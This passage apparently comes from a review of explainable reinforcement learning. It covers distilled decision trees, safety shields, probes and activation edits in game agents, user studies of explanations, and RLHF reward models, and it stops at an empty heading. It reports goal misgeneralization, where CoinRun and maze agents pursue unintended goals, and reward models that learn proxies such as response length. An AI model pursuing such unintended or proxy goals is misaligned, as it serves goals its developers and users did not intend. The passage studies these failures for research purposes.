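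Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by changing how its parts are connected. They trained a 199-node decision tree to imitate the network. In 100 three-week test episodes, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 and the network in 37. The researchers suggest the tree did better partly because the network was not fully trained and sometimes chose poor actions at random.

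The tree is a much less convincing account of the network. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, but a single path through the tree, which always ends in the same action, covers 89.6% of the samples, so much of the agreement could come from that one default action. When the researchers shuffled the inputs to test which ones mattered, the network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on how the grid was connected. An operator who relied on the tree to understand the network would get the wrong reasons for its actions. The tree also briefly pushed one line above 120% of its limit in an episode that it completed, which would not be visible in its total reward.

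*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports a tree that succeeded at the task without acting much like the network. The tree kept a pole balanced in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between a few levels of force, whereas the network had adjusted the force smoothly. On a real machine, this switching could wear out the motor.

### Explain the network or deploy the readable policy?

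*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should deploy the readable model. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and nobody knows which. The original would be unnecessary if the two always agreed. Even near-perfect agreement does not show that they use the same features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs from race and wrongly suggest that the model uses race.

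Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must perform worse. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data, and reading the models helped the team find errors in the data. But her examples are mostly predictions from records with meaningful features, while an agent has to act repeatedly. In some tasks, such as BipedalWalker and car racing, readable policies have performed clearly worse than neural networks.

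Other methods keep the network and make the limits on its actions readable. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) starts with a *shield*, a program that blocks actions with too high a risk of an accident. The shield calculates the risk from a model of the environment, assuming that the agent takes the safest available actions afterwards. Suppose the limit is 5% and the floor in E is slippery. Going right from D has a risk of 10%, so the shield blocks it but allows going up. In E, every move has a risk of at least 10%, so the shield allows only the safest ones.

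A shield is normally a huge table. Rieder and colleagues explain it with three kinds of tree. One sorts states by risk, another shows which actions the shield allows in a group of similar states, and the last shows how a blocked action could lead to an accident. For a three-lane highway, the table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The tree that sorts states by risk had 57 nodes, and the trees for allowed actions averaged about 45. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

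The first two kinds of tree match the shield exactly, so Rudin's objection to imperfect surrogates doesn't apply. But they explain only what the agent may do, not why it chooses one permitted action over another. They are also only as accurate as the model of the environment. If that model treats E as firm, the trees will clearly but wrongly show that going right from D is safe.

If a small readable policy performs as well as the network in realistic tests, Rudin's case for deploying it is strong, because the explanation is then the policy in use. But most of the readable policies above take named features, such as positions and speeds, as input. An agent with only a camera must first extract those features, usually with another neural network. If that network misidentifies a shadow as the ball, the paddle will go to the wrong place even if every rule in the tree is correct.

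## What can be learned from inside the network?

A tree that imitates a network may choose the same actions for different reasons, so some researchers study the network itself. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its *activations*. When the input is a picture, the activations usually form a stack of grids called *channels*, and each cell of a channel corresponds to a patch of the picture. Researchers read the activations to try to find out what information the network has extracted, then change them to test whether the agent's actions depend on that information.

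A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the network's activations. To train one for "the pit is to the right", a researcher records the robot's activations z in many states, labels each state yes or no, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is positive for yes and negative for no. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself. An *activation intervention* changes some activations while the network is running, then lets the network finish its calculation.

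A concept that a probe can read may not affect the agent's decisions. Suppose two numbers in the robot's network are both 1 when the pit is to the right and 0 otherwise, but the layer that chooses the action uses only the second. A probe that reads the first number is right every time, but only changing the second makes the robot act as if the pit had moved. A probe trained on both might give them equal weight, because they are always equal in its data.

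### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates its levels at random, so the agent can't memorise a route. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

The researchers calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the agent's value estimate. They then looked for the combinations of channels that accounted for most of these contributions, and for the images that activated each combination most strongly. Some combinations responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left. Knowing this helped explain a few odd errors. In one frame, the estimated chance of finishing the level jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the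 background had activated the coin detector.

To test their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored one combination v. The edit has the same effect as replacing the activations z at each position with

z − (v·z / ‖v‖²) v

which removes the part of z that lies along v and keeps the rest. They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed:

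| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A saliency map can show that a buzzsaw affects the agent's output. The edit tests the more specific claim that the agent uses this part of the network to avoid buzzsaws but not enemies. The result for enemies is less clear, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose about eightfold, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

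The edit also only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The edited agent hit far fewer of them than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. An edit that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use a feature.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that they could interpret these features only because the training levels varied so much. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000 levels. These judgements were subjective, though. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%.

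### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In CoinRun, every level ends with a coin and a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that this makes each object's contribution to the value estimate hard to interpret. If the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The total is the same in every normal level, and we can't tell from either version whether the agent would go after a coin placed somewhere else.

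Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on a similar version of the game and then moving the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend, like the robot that learned to reach the corner instead of the goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer.

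The policy and the value estimate had even learned different goals. The coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate, which was highest when the agent stood next to the end wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there. An explanation based on the value estimate would have been wrong about where the agent was going.

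In another game, agents collected keys and gained reward only for opening chests. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this kind of failure by behaviour alone, so a network can fail this way without representing a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such a representation in an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze.

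### Moving the cheese inside the network

During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was correct in 71.4% of mazes.

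About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent largely through the location of the cheese, but they carry some other information too.

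Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to the target square. Across all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

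Mini and colleagues describe the channels as a representation of the agent's goal. The evidence fits about as well with a more modest description, in which the channels register where the cheese is and later layers determine whether the agent goes there. The researchers also calculated the difference between the activations with and without cheese. When they subtracted it, the agent was much less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved as if there were none. Adding it did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, though one would expect it to if the difference represented how much the agent wanted cheese.

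### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planner or a model of the rules. Its three layers process the board three times before each move, and each layer has 32 activations for every square.

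The researchers trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, whether and from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, and whether and in which direction it will next push a box off the square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself. Their predictions also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, as expected if the agent used the time to refine a plan.

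To test whether the agent acts on these apparent plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

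| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Meaningless numbers sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time in the control, so the 56.2% success rate is less impressive than it would look without that comparison. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends further controls for similar experiments, including edits aimed at the wrong target.

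In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found plans in another agent of the same design without using probes. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that show the future path of a box or of the agent. For example, one channel is active on squares from which a box will move right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

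Editing the path channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing along the directions that probes had found. Channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for the agent's own movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight to some channels that merely correlate with the plan, like the unused number in the robot's network.

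They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

1. The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and targets.
2. At each pass, it extends these paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

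Deleting the weights through which two directions suppress each other left both paths active. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. This is only one level, but the result is impressive evidence because breaking an ability by editing a network is much easier than extending one.

The weights also revealed how the agent chooses between routes, which its behaviour would not. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels don't record length, so the agent doesn't compare route lengths, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. It usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they checked only the main findings on four other networks of the same design.

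### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network outputs candidate moves and an estimate of the result, which a search program uses to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict chess concepts from the network's layers at many stages of training. The concepts ranged from whether a player has both bishops to the overall score that Stockfish 8 gives a position.

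After 64,000 of a million training steps, a probe halfway through the network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in deeper layers. This suggests that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead. Some concepts, such as the difference in material, were easiest to read in early layers, so studying only the last layer could miss them.

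The probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated much more highly for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave such captures out because its search handles them separately.

McGrath and colleagues stress that these results are correlational. A probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept, and interventions are difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

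Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players might not have. They assumed that when AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to another, there is often a concept behind the choice. For each candidate, they looked for a vector v with few non-zero weights such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

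To select useful concepts, they trained an earlier version of the network on positions that exemplified each candidate and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a known strategic theme when Schut and colleagues shifted its activations towards that concept, which suggests that the network uses such concept vectors. But the evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts is less direct.

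Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved a new set. Converted from percentages, the numbers of puzzles in which they chose AlphaZero's move were:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
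| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small and the second set may have been easier. No control group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style, or the kind of answer the test rewarded, rather than the particular concepts.

### From game agents to larger models

These game agents are unusually easy to study because their activations keep the layout of the board or screen, so a person can look at a channel and recognise a path or a piece of cheese. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. Researchers can try to separate these quantities with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that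 learns to rebuild the activations from a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. They can then fix one feature at a high value to test whether the policy uses it.

The features still need labels, and labelling them has the same problem as probing. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a small game-playing agent, scores a feature by how often a human-defined concept is present when the feature is active. A high score shows that the feature and the concept occur together, but not that the agent uses the concept to choose its actions.

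The evidence for planning in language models is mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines how models write rhyming couplets. Probes could read information about upcoming words from the models' activations. To test whether the models used this information, the study replaced activations with ones from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In some models, the activations at the line break came to determine the rhyme, as if the model had stored it there before starting the second line. Other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

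In one case reported in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes could partly predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. Replacing the activations did not seem to have the effect that planning would require, and the paper describes planning as unlikely there. A probe may succeed in such a case because information about later events can also help predict the current word, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out.

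The methods carry over to large models better than the findings do. Showing that one Sokoban agent plans provides little evidence that a particular language model does, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of network internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A language-model agent that browses the web faces much more varied tasks and inputs.

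## Do explanations help people predict and correct agents?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers test whether explanations help either by asking people for their opinions, such as how satisfied they are or how much they trust the agent, or by giving them tasks, such as predicting an action, finding a fault or choosing the better of two agents. The two methods often produce conflicting results.

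Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on opinions. People use explanations for a purpose, usually to debug an agent or to work alongside one, and only their behaviour can show whether an explanation serves it. Opinions may also depend on who the participants are and on the wording of the questions. Gyevnar and Towers propose several tasks instead, and admit that each has drawbacks:

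| Task | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term plans |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Requires a separate agent for each goal |
| Identify the agent's next sub-goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Say what change to the state would alter the action | Counterfactual explanations often give away the answer |
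| Complete a task together with the agent | People may succeed without an explanation |

Gyevnar and Towers still consider opinions useful because they can indicate whether people are likely to adopt a method. Comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can also reveal explanations that leave them sure of something false. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do without one.

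### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips of Ms. Pac-Man that stopped just before a crucial turn. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the turns correctly and the saliency group 58.0%, not a significant difference.

The saliency maps replaced the screenshots, so the saliency group could not clearly see the walls or tell what each object was. They still did as well as the screenshot group, which suggests that the maps gave them some useful information. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. However, in a simpler test, people correctly judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they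 had just watched only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a small strategy game in which the agent has to attack one of four objects on each turn. They divided 124 people with no training in AI into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's choices and saw any explanation of a choice only after predicting it, so it could help only with later predictions. No group's predictions improved over time, and the group that predicted best varied from one choice to the next.

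At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Across all participants, seeing reward bars had a significant effect, but the effect of seeing saliency maps narrowly missed significance (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also exposed a fault. The agent expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friends at random, and the values still included the risk of such accidents after exploration had ended. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars, though most people who saw the bars missed it.

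Other researchers have language models describe the agent in words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate the agent. For each state, a language model then turns the tree's path to the chosen action into a short explanation. They tested this on a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The 29 participants predicted the next move, read an explanation and predicted again.

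The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with explanations based on the tree as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour, without the tree. This suggests that people predicted worse with explanations written without the tree than with none. Explanations by a human expert were not significantly better than those based on the tree.

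In a separate test, some agents explored every room before dealing with any rubble or victims. In 20 states where this strategy and a more direct one called for the same move, GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy 90% of the time when given the tree's path and never without it. Without the path, it assumed that the agent would rescue people as soon as possible, as a sensible person would. But these agents followed hand-written strategies, which are probably easier for a tree to copy than a trained network's policy.

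Another approach is to teach people the policy. In mathematics lessons, pupils who correct wrong solutions tend to remember the material better. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tried this with 39 people learning to predict the routes of two simulated robots. One group only predicted routes, and another also explained its predictions. The third group had to explain and correct a wrong route, such as a shortcut through mud that earlier participants had often chosen by mistake.

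Neither technique significantly improved predictions, either immediately or 24 to 36 hours later, when 30 people returned for a second test. The average number of correct answers rose between the tests in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that did not. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59), though Narayan interprets them as a sign of better retention.

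### Recognising agents and their goals

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could choose the better of two Pac-Man agents and describe an agent's strategy. Participants watched clips that were either random or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for their importance and variety, with or without saliency maps. They did significantly better on both tasks with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on.

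Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They asked 127 people about driving agents and 159 about Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it had no preference. Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both games. Choosing scenes with HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man without reward bars. Combining the two was no better overall than reward bars alone, although it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For example, one driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Its preference was identified by 55% of participants who saw both explanations, 44% of those who saw reward bars on frequently visited scenes, and 26% and 18% of the two groups without bars.

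The Pac-Man test favored the bars because the researchers decided which answers were correct partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which the bars display split by type of reward. The study therefore shows that people can read the bars, but it is weaker evidence that the bars help people understand what the agent will do.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* uses a test whose correct answers are known from how the agents were trained. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people a game frame with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing.

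| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing from a similar state during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The result for expected rewards depends heavily on one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal had negative expected rewards, and people recognised it 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

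The most useful explanation showed the agent playing and gave no reasons. The study had no group that watched ordinary game footage for the same length of time, which would have been a useful comparison.

Admoni and colleagues tested their text summaries, written by a language model, on three agents that had to unlock a door. One was efficient, one could see only nearby cells and one acted at random. Some of the 192 participants read the text summaries and others watched HIGHLIGHTS videos. Both groups tried to match each summary to one of three short clips of different agents. Both did better than guessing, and their results did not differ significantly for any agent.

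### Finding the cause of a failure

A *world model* is a network that predicts how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. Some agents learn one so that they can practise on its predictions instead of in the real environment. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use one to explain why an agent did not do what a user wanted:

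1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The world model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. A second network, the reverse world model, works backwards from that state and the action to the state that should have come before.
4. The user sees a picture of this earlier state next to the real one.

If an agent fails to use a stove because someone has moved it, the generated picture should show the stove in its old place. The reverse model learns from the agent's own experience, so it tends to produce states in which the agent took the action. But the procedure doesn't test whether the agent would take the action in the generated state.

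Singh and colleagues showed 70 people videos of agents failing to make coffee after something in the environment had changed. Everyone saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 people also saw the generated pictures. Participants chose an object from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
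|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Necessary object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Necessary object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Necessary object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

These are large improvements, but the agents were unusual. Singh and colleagues trained each one in a single, fixed layout so that any alteration would confuse it. The generated pictures probably looked much like that layout, so the task was similar to spotting the difference between two pictures. A photograph of the original layout might have helped just as much. An agent trained in many kitchens would have less definite expectations, and the pictures might be harder to use.

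### Explaining a team

Explanations become harder to follow when several agents act at once, each following its own policy and seeing only nearby cells. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise each episode in a diagram with one node per task, labelled with the agents that completed it. An arrow from one task to another means the first had to come earlier. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is uncertain. For nine agents with seven tasks, the diagram had 8 nodes, while separate graphs for each agent had 534 in total.

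For the user study, the researchers turned the diagrams into tables of assignments and lists of rules about the order of tasks. The 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with these summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. In another study, 21 people made predictions using written answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. The new method's answers distinguish what must happen from what may happen, for example by saying that another task "may need to be completed" first. People predicted significantly more accurately with these answers than with answers that listed only the conditions that were certain.

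### Satisfaction, trust and confidence

Opinions and performance improved together in some of these studies but not in others:

| Comparison | Performance | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips (Huber and colleagues) | Better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | More satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
| With or without generated pictures (Singh and colleagues) | Better with pictures | More satisfaction and trust, less reported effort |
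| Written answers about a team (Boggess and colleagues) | Better with the new method | Higher on all seven ratings |
| Summaries of a team (Boggess and colleagues) | Better with the new method | Higher on one of seven ratings |
| With or without reward bars (Septon and colleagues) | Better with bars | Little difference |
| Language-model explanations with or without a tree (Zhang and colleagues) | Better with the tree | No significant preference |
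| Text or video summaries (Admoni and colleagues) | No significant difference | 75.5% preferred text |

In the study of team summaries, participants learned their scores before they rated the methods, but most ratings still hardly differed. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have found the flowchart style of the separate graphs more familiar. In the coffee experiment, both groups had watched the same agents fail four times, but people who saw the generated pictures reported more trust, which is not obviously a good result when the agent is unreliable.

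People's confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy either. In the goal-identification study, people were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Their more confident answers were more often correct when they saw videos, but less often correct when they read descriptions of the next action. Similarly, people who read text summaries of the short-sighted agent were significantly more confident than people who watched videos, but not significantly more accurate.

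### Why the results conflict

Whether an explanation helps depends largely on how well it suits the question. Reward bars suit questions about an agent's priorities, and Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task. SARFA maps could hint at the best move in a chess puzzle, but to identify a goal in Ms. Pac-Man, people had to guess why a region mattered to the agent, and they tended to guess wrong. Presentation may matter too. Huber and colleagues put saliency maps on moving video, where details are easy to miss, while Septon and colleagues showed their bars beside still images.

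Extra information also takes effort to use. In the strategy game, for three of the 14 choices, people who had both saliency maps and reward bars made the worst predictions and people who had neither made the best. For one of these choices, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to take every factor into account. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations when people ask for them, since people could predict some choices well without any.

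People can also be satisfied with an explanation that is wrong. Participants in the rescue study could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. In interviews, some said that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but they still liked it at least as much as the alternative because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants in Admoni and colleagues' study praised the text summaries for giving reasons that the videos lacked. One participant, who noticed that the agent sometimes turned unexpectedly, wrote that "the summary explains why". But the language model had only the agent's rewards and descriptions of what it saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the summaries' main points against videos, and the average precision score was about 82%. None of them could confirm,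 for example, that one agent "frequently checks for walls".

Researchers often design explanations that suit their own needs. A developer who sees that an agent expects penalties it will never receive can change the learning algorithm, but a user can't. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation made for debugging may not help users decide when to trust an agent. Singh and colleagues chose to show users how the surroundings would have to differ for the agent to act differently, because a user can move a stove even if they can't retrain the agent. Participants in their study identified what had changed in a kitchen, but the study did not let them fix it and see whether the agent then made coffee.

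## What did a reward model learn from human preferences, and from which judgements?

Most of the agents described so far learned from a programmed reward, so anyone could look up what earned a point. Nobody can write a program that reliably scores how helpful a piece of advice is. Chatbot developers therefore show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. Its scores serve as the chatbot's reward. To explain the chatbot, we also have to explain the reward model and the human judgements behind it.

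### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, describe the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses:

1. The language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person chooses the better one.
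2. The reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original.

The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy.

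Step 2 uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two options have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

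Step 3 maximises

average score − β × D(policy, original model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that SARFA also uses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, and their scores are 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people judged, where the scores are most reliable.

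### Where the goal can change

The goal can change at each step between the developer and the policy. Suppose a developer wants accurate answers. The people comparing responses may not have time to check facts, so they choose the answer that sounds more confident. If confident answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to score length. The policy may then learn yet another goal, like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

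Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, point out that when a policy does badly, the fault may lie in the learned reward or in the training that followed. Watching the finished policy doesn't show which, and training a policy to check a reward takes a lot of computation. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* examines the effect of that later training separately. It trains probes to estimate, from a language model's activations after RLHF, the feedback a response would have received, and compares these estimates with the true feedback.

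### What comparisons leave open

Even perfect human judgements don't determine a unique reward. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% preference as scores of 2 and 1. A reward model could add 100 to the score of every response to cooking prompts and nothing for tax prompts. No comparison would reveal this, because people compare responses to the same prompt. It wouldn't change the best policy either, since the policy chooses among responses to the prompt it receives. A single score therefore means little on its own, and an explanation should concern the gap between two responses to the same prompt.

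A more serious problem arises if better answers are always longer. Suppose a response with quality 2 and length 2 beats one with quality 1 and length 1 in 73% of comparisons. Three quite different rewards fit this result equally well. The table shows what they predict when a padded response (quality 1, length 3) competes with a concise one (quality 2, length 1):

| Reward | Gap in the original comparison | Score, padded | Score, concise | Chance that the padded response wins |
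|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Length | 1 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 × quality − 2 × length | 1 | −3 | 4 | 0.1% |

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. The developer needs some in which the better response is shorter.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

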